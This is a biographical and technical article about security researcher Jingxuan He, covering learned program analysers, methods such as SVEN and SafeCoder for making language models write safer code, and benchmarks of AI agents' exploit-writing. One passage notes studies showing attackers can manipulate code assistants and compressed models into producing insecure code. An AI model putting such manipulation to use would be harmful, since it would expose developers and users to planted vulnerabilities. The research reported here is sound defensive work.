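# Jingxuan He: research career from ETH Zurich to UC Berkeley

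## Career, collaborators and publication record

Jingxuan He is a computer scientist who works on security and machine learning. He earned his doctorate in Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, then joined Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher. In Zurich he first built tools that learn from existing code to find faults in software. In 2023 he began studying AI systems that write code and whether that code is safe. At Berkeley he has also helped measure how well such systems can attack existing programs.

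Other researchers share his name. A bibliography page headed *Jingxuan He* belongs to a researcher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou who published at least ten papers between 2016 and 2025, some on video editing. Because the years overlap, a search by name returns papers by both men, and only affiliations and co-authors distinguish them. Vechev is the last author of all thirteen papers on the security researcher's Zurich list, and Song is the last author of the three Berkeley benchmark papers discussed here.

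### Zurich: from program analysis to language models

Vechev runs the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. Jingxuan He was publishing there by 2018, the date of the earliest paper on his SRI Lab page. The lab now works on reliable and secure machine learning, mostly on large language models, but it came to that subject from programming languages. Its older news items cover program verification, concurrency and a checker for blockchain code. Six companies have grown out of the group, including DeepCode (AI for code) and ChainSecurity (security verification), both of which other firms have since bought.

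The lab's older field was program analysis, in which software works out what another program does or may do, with or without running it. One use is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. Such a flaw can be as small as writing a few bytes past the end of the memory the program has set aside. Jingxuan He's first listed paper, DEBIN (2018), belongs to this field and presents a tool that predicts names and types missing from a compiled program.

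Two techniques recur in his early papers. Fuzzing tests a program with many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Testers usually combine it with sanitizers, which are checks added to the program that crash it with an error report as soon as it misuses memory. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) credits OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, with finding over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects by May 2025. Fuzzing can also be slow. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 324 days before fuzzing tools expose a flaw in the projects that OSS-Fuzz covers.

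Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values to find which inputs lead down which path. Suppose a program crashes only when its input x satisfies 3x + 7 = 3,000,001. A fuzzer that picks numbers at random would find the right one only by luck. A symbolic executor keeps x as an unknown until it reaches the test, then uses a solver to find that x is 999,998. The number of paths is a problem, though, because each further yes-or-no test can double it, and thirty tests in a row may produce more than a billion. In 2019 He and four co-authors combined fuzzing and symbolic execution for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and in 2021 he returned to the question of which paths a symbolic executor should try first.

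After 2022, Jingxuan He's papers turn to language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text or code. The 2023 paper with Vechev was about making these models write more secure code, and all five listed papers from 2024 deal with language models in some way.

His co-authors also changed, except for Vechev, who appears throughout the list. He wrote three papers each with Veselin Raychev and Petar Tsankov, all between 2018 and 2021, and three each with Mark Vero and Niels Mündler, all from 2024.

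ETH's repository dates the thesis, *Machine Learning for Code: Security and Reliability*, to 23 September 2024, though the entry's data are marked as not yet validated. The examiners were Vechev, Eran Yahav, Charles Sutton and Thorsten Holz. Holz was also a co-author two years later.

### Berkeley: benchmarks and larger teams

None of He's published biographies gives the date of his move to Berkeley. *CyberGym* listed Berkeley as his affiliation when it first appeared in June 2025, so he probably started between autumn 2024 and then. He may have started earlier, since a postdoc can begin before the university files the thesis.

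The latest dated biography that calls him a Berkeley postdoc accompanied *Security: A Next Frontier in AI Coding*, a talk at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore on 10 April 2026. A June 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues for that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning still lists him at Berkeley, but without a job title. No later appointment was found.

Song is a professor of computer science whose interests include deep learning, security, privacy and decentralised technology. She co-directs Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. Jingxuan He's work with her group centres on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work on a task over many steps. In the attack-writing tests in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), successful attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 50 minutes and 257 calls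 to the model on average.

Three co-authors stand out from his time at Berkeley. Zhun Wang, a doctoral student who came to AI from cybersecurity, co-wrote all three benchmark papers and is first author of two. Tianneng Shi shared the lead on *CyberGym* and its 2026 successor. Wenbo Guo, at UC Santa Barbara, co-wrote the two 2026 papers.

*ExploitGym* also involved Holz's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, more or less by accident. Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch describes how this happened in Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). In early February 2026, the advisor of Nico Schiller, a researcher at the institute, proposed testing how well the leading models could write exploits. An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into actual harm, such as unauthorised access. The idea came from talks with people at Google. Schiller was already building a prototype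 when one of the *CyberGym* authors, whom the article does not name, visited to give a talk, and it turned out that the Berkeley team was planning much the same thing. The joint paper followed in May, with Holz as second-to-last author.

Seven of the paper's sixteen authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models the benchmark tests, which raises a concern about independence. According to the paper, the academic authors, including He, developed the benchmark design and the experimental methods. The companies gave feedback on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. This division of work reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a company that helps test its own model still has some influence on the result.

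### Where he publishes, and in what position

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. CCS, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, covers computer security from cryptography to attacks on software. PLDI (Programming Language Design and Implementation) covers languages, compilers and program analysis. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are the big general conferences on machine learning. ICLR originally focused on how neural networks represent data, but the three now overlap heavily.

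The thirteen papers on He's SRI page divide as follows:

| Venue | Field | Papers | He as first or joint first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Computer security | 4 | 4 |
| PLDI | Programming languages | 2 | 2 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 3 | 2 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 2 | 0 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 1 | 0 |
| Preprint only | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **13** | **8** |

Jingxuan He was first author on all the security and programming-language papers. Up to the end of 2023, he was first author on seven of eight papers. The exception was TFix, a 2021 tool for repairing coding errors, on which he was second to Berkay Berabi. He was first author on only one of the five papers from 2024, and shared that position with Vero. On the other four, younger researchers such as Mündler and Kazuki Egashira are listed first, and He is second, third or fourth.

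The list of thirteen publications stops in 2024, so it leaves out the Berkeley benchmarks and BaxBench, which tests how secure AI-written code is.

At Berkeley he moves further down the author lists. He is third of six on *CyberGym*, then fourteenth of sixteen on both *ExploitGym* and *CyberGym-E2E*. In security and machine learning, the first authors have usually done most of the hands-on work, while the last ones have supervised it. His place on *ExploitGym*, between Guo and Holz with Song last, looks like that of a junior supervisor, and it continues a shift that began in his last year in Zurich. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, however. His own technical work is easier to judge from the papers he led in Zurich than from the large Berkeley projects, where his share is hard to isolate.

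### Awards

*Large Language Models for Code: Security Hardening and Adversarial Testing*, by He and Vechev, won the CCS Distinguished Paper Award in 2023.

He also holds the ETH Medal for an outstanding doctoral thesis, according to the biographies for his talks in 2025 and 2026. IRB's *Mikhail Rudinskiy awarded the prestigious ETH Zurich Medal*, a Swiss biomedical institute's notice about a different winner, reports that under 8% of successful doctoral candidates receive it, with 35 medals among 459 graduates in the 2023–2024 academic year. There is little independent confirmation of He's medal. The SRI Lab's news archive reports doctoral medals for Raychev, Dimitar Dimitrov and Timon Gehr but not for him. However, the archive is incomplete, and there is no particular reason to doubt the three university hosts that all printed the same line.

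Those biographies also say that his work has been adopted by "leading AI labs like Anthropic". The wording for his talk at Stanford in November 2025 was narrower, describing adoption "for model evaluations". Wang, Shi and colleagues likewise report that the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have used *CyberGym* in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. So the labs adopted a way of measuring models, but not necessarily his methods for making models write safer code.

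### The research programme in his talks

He has presented his research as a single programme in at least three talks with the same title: *Security* at Stanford on 6 November 2025, *Security* at Rutgers on 26 February 2026, and the NTU talk in April. He starts from the premise that AI is changing how people write software and may be leaving "security debt" behind. The phrase adapts "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Security debt consists of flaws that somebody will have to find and fix, unless an attacker finds them first. At Stanford he asked whether AI was creating such debt, but the February abstract treated the risk as given.

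He starts with measurement and relies on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or agents. CyberGym tests how well agents can reproduce and discover vulnerabilities, as an attacker would. BaxBench measures how often models put security flaws into the code they write.

He then turns to repair, which he calls making generated code secure by design. He uses two methods. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case secure code. Constrained decoding blocks any next token that would break a given rule as the model writes. He takes the rules from type systems, which govern what kind of value may go where in a program and prevent, for example, a number from being used where text is required. The Stanford abstract describes this method as "provably eliminating entire classes of bugs". That is a strong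 claim, but it concerns type errors, and a program that satisfies every typing rule can still leak a user's password.

The talk does not follow the order in which he did the work. He and Vero published their fine-tuning method at ICML in 2024, a year before *CyberGym* appeared, so the benchmark cannot have prompted it, even if the abstracts include the phrase "building on these findings". The programme is better read as an argument for why the pieces belong together. None of the three abstracts mentions the learned program analysers of 2018 to 2022, which are the subject of seven of the thirteen papers on his Zurich list.

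## Learned program analysers tested on real software

Program analysis tools depend on rules of thumb. For example, a symbolic executor cannot follow every path through a large program, so it needs a rule for choosing the next one. Experts traditionally write this rule by hand. In three of his seven papers from 2018 to 2022, Jingxuan He kept the conventional tool and replaced a hand-written rule with one learned from data.

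*Learning to Explore Paths for Symbolic Execution* (He, Sivanrupan and colleagues, 2022) summarises the approach in four steps: find what limits the tool, turn it into a prediction problem, collect examples of good decisions, and retrain the model in several rounds. The conventional tool still provides the guarantees. If a model picks a poor path, the symbolic executor wastes some time, but a programmer can still run and check any failing input it produces. In He's other four papers from these years, beginning with DEBIN in 2018, the model's guesses go straight to the user.

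### DEBIN: recovering names from compiled programs

A compiler turns source code into machine code and stores it in a file called a binary. Developers often strip the binary before release, which deletes the names and types of its variables and functions. An analyst who has only the stripped file, as is usual with malware, sees numbered functions that read from unnamed addresses.

In an example from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, DEBIN renames the function `sub_4013f0` to `read_header`. The function fetches the value 8 bytes past its first input. DEBIN labels that input as a file called `stream` and the value as the file's `size`.

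The tool first has to find the variables. A processor keeps values in registers, a small set of fast storage slots, and the same register may hold a variable at one instruction and a temporary result at the next. DEBIN learns to tell these apart, a task that She, Pei and Shah describe in *Learning Program Dependencies with ML* as learning the dependency between variables and registers.

DEBIN then predicts the names and types together. It links related elements of the program in a graph, scores how well each combination of labels fits its training data, and searches for labels with a high total score. For example, if a program passes two unnamed values to a routine that copies text, calling one `source` makes `destination` a better guess for the other, even if the evidence for either name alone is weak.

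DEBIN was trained on thousands of binaries that still had their names and types, so nobody had to label anything by hand. On programs for x64, the usual processor type in PCs, 68.8% of its answers were correct (precision), and it found 68.3% of what it should have found (recall). In real malware, it exposed suspicious use of libraries and code for reading internet address settings.

Later tools outperformed DEBIN. In a comparison run by its developers, a graph neural network scored 45.5 at naming functions in stripped binaries, on a measure that combines precision and recall, while DEBIN scored 33.7. DEBIN had scored 68 in 2018 on a different task and different test programs, and the drop suggests how much such scores depend on the test.

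### Teaching a fuzzer to imitate a slower tool

Fuzzing is fast but often misses the right input, and the more thorough alternative, symbolic execution, is slow. *Learning to Fuzz from Symbolic Execution with Application to Smart Contracts* (2019) combines the two through imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy the decisions of an expert, in this case a symbolic executor.

Smart contracts are hard to test because their behavior depends on earlier calls. For example, a crowdfunding contract might pay refunds only after someone has contributed and the campaign has failed. A tester that calls the refund function first won't reach the code that issues refunds. It has to make the right calls in the right order, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

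The team first ran the symbolic executor on thousands of contracts, recorded the transactions that reached new code, and trained a neural network on these records. For each new transaction, the network chooses which function to call, what inputs to use, which account should send it, and how much money to attach. This works partly because many contracts do similar jobs, so a sequence that reaches new code in one is a good guess for another. The finished fuzzer, ILF, runs without the symbolic executor, which is slow and used only for training.

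ILF generated 148 transactions per second. In an evaluation on over 18,000 contracts for the Ethereum blockchain, *Learning to Fuzz from Symbolic Execution* reports that ILF achieved 33% more code coverage (the share of a program's code that the tests run) than existing fuzzers. ILF also detected more vulnerabilities than either the fuzzers or the symbolic execution tools in the comparison. Detecting vulnerabilities matters more for security than coverage does, since a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. Within about three years, other groups had built contract testers that found more vulnerabilities than ILF in their own comparisons.

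Language models have since changed this kind of work. *LLAMA* (2025) uses a language model to guide the choice of starting inputs for a contract fuzzer, which switches to symbolic execution when it stalls. The system detected 132 of 148 known vulnerabilities. AI agents such as those in CyberGym can read a program, write an input meant to break it and run the test themselves.

### Learning which path to try next

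The 2021 system, Learch, changes only the order in which symbolic execution explores a program's paths. A program with three yes/no branches has up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and one with n branches has up to 2^n. If there is time for only four of the eight and the tool picks the four that begin with "yes", it never runs the code behind the first "no". Yet two paths, yes-yes-yes and no-no-no, could run both sides of every branch, so a good choice of paths can make up for a short time limit.

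At any moment a symbolic executor holds a set of states, which are partly explored paths that it could continue. On Coreutils, the standard Unix command-line programs such as `ls` and `cp`, He and colleagues counted 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Existing strategies rank states by simple properties such as depth. Learch instead tries to predict what a state is worth:

reward = new code covered by tests that continue from the state ÷ time spent on the state and everything that follows from it

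In the worked example, the first block of a small program leads to either block b or block c. Going through c eventually covers four new blocks but takes 10 units of time, partly because one path goes round a loop and finds nothing new, so the reward is 4/10, or 0.4. Going through b covers only two new blocks but takes 4 units, for a reward of 2/4, or 0.5. By this measure b is the better choice, although c leads to more code.

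Nobody can calculate the reward until exploration ends, so Learch learns to estimate it. The team ran hand-written strategies on half of the Coreutils programs, calculated the rewards afterwards and trained a neural network to predict them from features of each state. They then explored the training programs again with the learned strategy, added the new data and repeated the process. Some of the features came from the older heuristics written by experts.

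The team built Learch into KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine, to test it. On the other half of Coreutils, Learch covered about 614 lines, probably an average per program, while three hand-written strategies and a portfolio that combined several covered 537 to 572. Learch also found 88 violations of the kind a sanitizer detects, compared with 77 for the best alternative. Each alternative found 6 to 10 violations that Learch missed, which is a reason to run more than one strategy.

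Learch's advantage was smaller on ten other real programs, where it found 24 violations, the same number as the best hand-written strategy. It did better as a source of starting inputs for AFL, a popular fuzzer, which found 128 violations with Learch's inputs and 118 with those from the best alternative. The gain in paths discovered ranged from 16% on `objcopy` to 2% on `make`. A model trained on small command-line utilities was thus still useful on other programs, but the results do not show a large or uniform improvement.

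### Numerical analysis, naming and repair

Lait (2020) applies the same approach to numerical analysis, which works out, without running a program, what values its variables can take. This can prove, for example, that a program never reads past the end of a list, but tracking many constraints can make it very slow. Lait learns which constraints are redundant and drops them. On the programs that were slowest to analyse, it was orders of magnitude faster than a leading conventional library and kept about 98% of the original precision.

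Two systems from 2021 rely more directly on the model's output. *Learning to Find Naming Issues with Big Code and Small Supervision* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2021) collects common naming patterns from large amounts of code and filters out false alarms with a classifier trained on a small labelled set. About 70% of its reports were correct, compared with at most 16% for earlier deep-learning methods. *TFix* (Berabi, He and colleagues, 2021) repairs errors with a language model that was trained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on corrections for 52 types of error in JavaScript, a language used mainly for websites. Berabi and colleagues report that it fixed the error in 67% of cases.

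### Why artificial bugs mislead bug detectors

Poor precision was common among learned bug detectors, including the earlier naming detectors. They often scored above 90% in the laboratory, but fewer than one in ten of their warnings on real code was correct. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev set out to explain why in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022).

Real bugs with known locations are scarce, so researchers usually make their own. They take correct programs, swap a variable or an operator at random, and train a model to tell the altered versions from the originals. The model does very well on test sets built the same way. But a random swap may put a file name where a loop counter belongs, a mistake few programmers would make. This difference between artificial and real bugs is known as distribution shift.

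Training sets also usually hold equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, whereas in practice the ratio is closer to 1 to 2,000. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 5% of correct functions. On a balanced test set, about 95% of its warnings are right. At 1 to 2,000, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms for every bug in the code, and fewer than 1% of its warnings are right.

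The team separated the two effects with a detector for variable misuse, where a programmer has used the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on artificial bugs. When the team replaced these with real bugs from code on GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added correct code in realistic amounts, precision dropped to 3%. So the artificial bugs mainly caused the detector to miss real ones, and the unrealistic balance of buggy and correct code led to an underestimate of its false alarms.

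Their remedy was to train in two stages. For variable misuse, the first stage used 147,409 Python functions with artificial bugs and an equal number of correct ones to teach the model the basic task. The second used only 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The test set came from separate code repositories and had 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions. The table compares this method with four alternatives, for variable misuse and for wrong operators (such as `<` in place of `<=`).

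| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed in one stage | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Two stages, artificial bugs in both | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Two stages, real bugs in the second | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

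Training on artificial and real bugs together failed because the artificial ones far outnumbered the real ones. Training on artificial bugs at a realistic ratio of buggy to correct code made the detector report fewer bugs, which raised precision but removed most of the recall. Using real bugs in the second training stage improved both precision and recall.

For variable misuse, the percentages imply that the detector trained only on artificial bugs found 119 of the 336 real bugs but issued about 3,470 warnings in total. The two-stage version found 46 with just 71 warnings. A programmer might well read 71 warnings but would almost certainly give up on 3,470. The two-stage version still missed 290 bugs. For wrong operators, the trade-off was much better because precision rose more than fivefold while recall fell only slightly.

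He and colleagues also changed the loss, the penalty that training reduces. They used −(1 − p)² log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. The factor (1 − p)² is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0025 at p = 0.95, so the thousands of easy, correct functions add very little to the loss. This and the other refinements helped far less than the second stage did. Removing any one refinement still left precision on variable misuse at 49% or higher.

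The team then scanned the current code of 1,118 public repositories for the same two kinds of bug. Two of the authors judged a random 100 of the 427 warnings about variables and found 50 bugs, 10 code quality issues and 40 false alarms. Only 14 of 100 warnings about operators were false alarms, but 80 were quality issues and just 6 were bugs. After the team filtered out the common style warnings, a new sample contained 37 bugs and 52 false alarms. A third detector, for function inputs in the wrong order, raised 80 false alarms in 100 warnings. These results are respectable for code that nobody had prepared for the test, although independent judges would have made them more convincing.

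The study implies that a learned analyser's high test score means little unless the test resembles the code people will use the tool on, both in its bugs and in how rare they are. A few hundred real examples can help more than another hundred thousand artificial ones, once the model has learned the basics. The researchers expected this to hold for more complex bugs, including security vulnerabilities, but tested only three simple kinds.

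The effect of a mismatch between training data and real code also depends on what the model is used for. Learch lost most of its lead outside Coreutils, possibly because the new programs differed from its training data, but the result was a less efficient search. A bug detector's mistakes on unfamiliar code, by contrast, reach the programmer as false alarms or missed bugs.

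## Experiments on making language models write safer code

Two programs can do the same job while only one of them is safe. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by the name a customer types in. A programmer could write either of these lines in Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", (name,))
```

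Both lines return the right orders for a customer called Smith. But the first pastes the name into the command, so nothing marks where the programmer's text ends and the customer's begins. Even the name O'Brien causes an error, because its apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database reads `Brien` as part of the command. An attacker can use the same weakness to insert their own commands, which is called SQL injection. The second line sends the name separately, so the database treats whatever the customer types only as a name.

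Language models learn from public code, which contains plenty of both safe and unsafe examples. Jingxuan He has worked on several ways to make them write safe code.

### The secure rate

His early experiments usually measure the secure rate, the share of generated programs in which a checker finds no vulnerability. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) discard duplicates and programs that do not compile, then check the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. For each task, CodeQL checks only for the type of vulnerability the task is likely to provoke.

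Suppose a model writes ten programs. One does not compile, and another is an exact copy of an unsafe program, which leaves eight. If CodeQL flags two of those, the secure rate is 6/8, or 75%.

Security checks can miss vulnerabilities. In one set of tests in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), 62% to 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, but static analysis tools, which don't run the code, flagged only about 5% of the insecure ones. The targeted checks in He and Vechev's work should do better within their narrow scope, but a program can pass a check for SQL injection and still contain another flaw.

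### SVEN: steering a model without changing it

He and Vechev's award-winning method, SVEN, adds a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the user's prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Training the prefix for CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, took about an hour.

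The training data are pairs of functions from GitHub, one from before a security fix and one from after it. He and Vechev took them from existing collections but checked them by hand, because many of the supposed fixes were not security fixes. One change only altered a directory name but had been included because its description contained the words "path" and "fix". They kept 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine types of vulnerability. Training on a collection about 19 times larger, without the manual checks, gave worse results on both security and correctness.

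SVEN compares the two versions of each function and marks the code that the fix changed. The marked code teaches the prefix what makes a program safe or unsafe. On the rest, training keeps the model's predictions close to what they were before. For CodeGen-2.7B, the loss is:

loss = error on changed code + 4 × failure to separate safe from vulnerable code + 1.6 × drift from the original model on unchanged code

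The weights are a compromise. When He and Vechev raised the weight of 4, the model wrote fewer correct programs, and when they raised the weight of 1.6, it became harder to steer towards safe code.

They tested SVEN on 18 short tasks, with 25 programs per task and ten repetitions. With SVEN, the secure rate of CodeGen-2.7B rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. One task asked for code to list a directory chosen by the user. On average, 4.1 of the original model's 18.6 valid programs for this task were secure, compared with all 21.8 written with SVEN. Adding the comment "The following code is secure" to the prompt did not have this effect.

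SVEN also helped with some types of vulnerability it had not been trained on. The secure rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on one group of four new types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another group of thirteen.

To check that the model could still program, He and Vechev used HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. The share that CodeGen-2.7B solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. They considered such losses minor, and with 100 attempts per problem the difference almost disappeared (41.6% against 41.0%). But a developer who accepts the first suggestion would get about a sixth fewer correct solutions. These scores are now dated, since CodeGen was weak at programming by the standards of a year or two later.

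### Safe code that does not work

The main criticism of SVEN's evaluation is that the scores for security and correctness came from different programs, so nobody knew how many of the secure programs worked. Correctness was tested on HumanEval, which has little to do with security. As *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out, a program can avoid every weakness by doing nothing. If only three of the six secure programs in the made-up sample above work, the secure rate is still 75%, but only three of the ten attempts give a developer a program that is both safe and useful.

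Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, tested both properties on the same programs. The paper came from Yizheng Chen's group at the University of Maryland and introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks covering 34 types of vulnerability. Each task has tests that check whether the program does what the prompt asks. The results for CodeGen-2.7B were:

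| Measure | Original model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rate | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Programs that work | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Secure share of working programs | 40.9% | 51.8% |

SVEN raised the secure rate by about 18 percentage points, but the share of programs that were both secure and working rose by only 3 points. In one case the model wrote only comments, which are secure but do nothing. In another, where the task was to remove an email address from a database, it wrote an incomplete query. On a task to create a web page greeting the user by name, SVEN's secure rate was 100%, but only 4% of its programs were both secure and correct, compared with 18% for the original model.

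This is a serious objection to the secure rate, but it does not show that SVEN had no effect, because SVEN's working programs were safer than the original model's (last row of the table). The test was also harder than He and Vechev's, because 58 of the 91 tasks involved vulnerabilities outside SVEN's training data. But limited training data does not fully explain the results. On 11 of the 33 tasks with vulnerabilities covered by that data, SVEN produced fewer secure, working programs than the original model, despite an equal or higher secure rate.

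In a 2026 university lecture, *Insecurity of AI Coding Assistants*, Chen still used SVEN to show what is wrong with the secure rate. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on another method for making generated code safer, makes the same criticism of separate scoring.

### SafeCoder: security as part of ordinary training

SVEN was built for models that complete unfinished code. By 2024, many programmers were instead asking chatbots for code in plain language. Developers prepare models for this through instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning them on example requests and good answers. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, a method that adds security to this stage.

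They also automated much of the data collection. They searched 145 million GitHub changes for keywords and other signs of a security fix, which left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes. After removing poor examples and reducing the share of the most common vulnerability types, the team had 465 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in six programming languages. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a request that didn't mention security and that either version of the code would satisfy. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268 examples covering 25 types of vulnerability.

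SafeCoder mixes these security examples with a much larger set of ordinary ones. From an ordinary example, the model learns to reproduce the answer as usual. From a security example, it learns only from the code that differs between the secure and vulnerable versions. If p is the probability the model gives a token, the penalty is −log p for a token in the secure version and −log(1 − p) for one in the vulnerable version.

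For example, a function that creates an encryption key may have a secure version that uses 2,048 bits and a vulnerable version that uses 1,024, which is too short. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model away from the short key without changing how it writes the rest of the function.

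The team tested six models on 60 tasks and compared SafeCoder with ordinary instruction tuning:

| Model | Secure rate, ordinary tuning | Secure rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
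| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

He and colleagues describe this as "security-for-free", although all six models scored slightly lower on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, five of the six did as well as before or better. In a comparison using the same training data, SVEN traded some correctness for security, while SafeCoder did well on both.

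However, SafeCoder's success depended heavily on its training examples. On types of vulnerability missing from the training data, Mistral's secure rate rose from 57.7% to 67.4%, but the rates of the other three models tested either barely changed or fell. The models had apparently learned particular fixes rather than how to write secure code in general. The team also used CodeQL both to choose training examples and to score the results, so the scores would overstate the safety of a model that had only learned to write code CodeQL accepts.

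SafeCoder, which appeared a few months before CodeGuard+, also measured security and correctness on separate tasks, so it did not answer the criticism of SVEN either. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) later tested both SafeCoder and SVEN with several security checkers and functional tests. CodeQL rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs secure, but only 10.2% passed every security check and also worked. For SVEN, the figures were 66.3% and 7.0%. Part of the drop comes from the stricter security checks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of broken code. But they show that a secure rate of 90% doesn't indicate how often a programmer would get safe, usable code.

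Security training can also be undone or bypassed. Jingxuan He co-authored studies showing that attackers can manipulate code assistants and compressed models (versions shrunk to run on cheaper hardware) into writing insecure code. A good security score for one version of a model therefore does not guarantee that every product built on it is safe.

### Ruling out type errors while the model writes

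SVEN and SafeCoder make safe code more likely but do not guarantee it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that offers a guarantee, but against type errors rather than security flaws. The method uses constrained decoding to enforce the typing rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Jingxuan He and Niels Mündler led the project jointly.

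Each time the model proposes a token, a checker tests whether the unfinished program could still be completed into a well-typed one. If it couldn't, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model tries again. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it works on finished programs and would reject almost any half-written line.

In one example, CodeLlama 34B passed a number called `num` to `parseInt`, a function that expects text, and the program did not compile. With the checker on, the model could not do this and instead wrote `num.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The checker had established that a conversion was possible by searching the operations available on a number for a sequence that produces text.

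The method excludes these errors from any program the model finishes, within the part of TypeScript that the checker covers:

- broken syntax, such as a misplaced semicolon
- names that the program has not defined
- operations that a value does not have, such as calling a number as if it were a function
- function inputs of the wrong type or in the wrong number
- results of the wrong type, or functions that sometimes return no result at all
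- new values for something declared constant

In the team's tests of six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, about 94% of compilation errors were type errors and the other 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote programs from a description, the method cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect syntax checker would have cut them by 9% and 5%.

Far fewer extra programs worked than compiled, since code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The number of correct programs rose by 3.5% on average when models wrote code from a description, and by 37% when they repaired code that did not compile. Stronger models had less to gain; Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

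The checker did not cover all of TypeScript, so the team used it only when rewriting programs that had failed to compile. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from having a second attempt. Some errors also remained, mostly because a model steered away from one mistake then rambled until it ran out of time or space. On average, the checker made writing programs about 40% to 50% slower.

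Mündler and colleagues did not measure security, which is different from type safety. Both database queries at the start of this section would pass the type checker if translated into TypeScript, because each gives text to a function that expects text. The type does not record whether the text came from the programmer or from a stranger. A programmer could define a separate type for untrusted text, but the rules in these experiments did not require one.

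Constrained decoding can also target security directly. Fu and colleagues made CodeGen use safer functions or include particular checks, and 51% of its programs were then both secure and correct, compared with 36% for SVEN under the best ordinary settings. But they wrote the rules by hand for each task, knowing which flaw it was likely to provoke, and in a real project that is often the hardest thing to work out.

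### SecPI: teaching a model to look for the risk

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch security risks. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, found that the models often miss these risks. When the researchers asked QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, for a web page that welcomes a user by name, its reasoning did not address the possibility that the "name" might contain malicious code. When they reminded it to write secure code, it only removed the spaces around the name. Such reminders also lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on ordinary programming problems, by 6.2% and 4.1%.

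SecPI, a joint project of the Berkeley and Zurich groups with Jingxuan He among its authors, trains a model to consider security without a reminder. It has three steps:

1. A language model searches an existing collection of programming problems for those where a solution could contain a vulnerability. This produced 1,327 problems.
2. A second model, DeepSeek R1, solves them under detailed instructions to list the possible vulnerabilities, draft the code, and then check and revise it.
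3. The model being trained learns to reproduce the reasoning and the solution from the problem alone, without the instructions.

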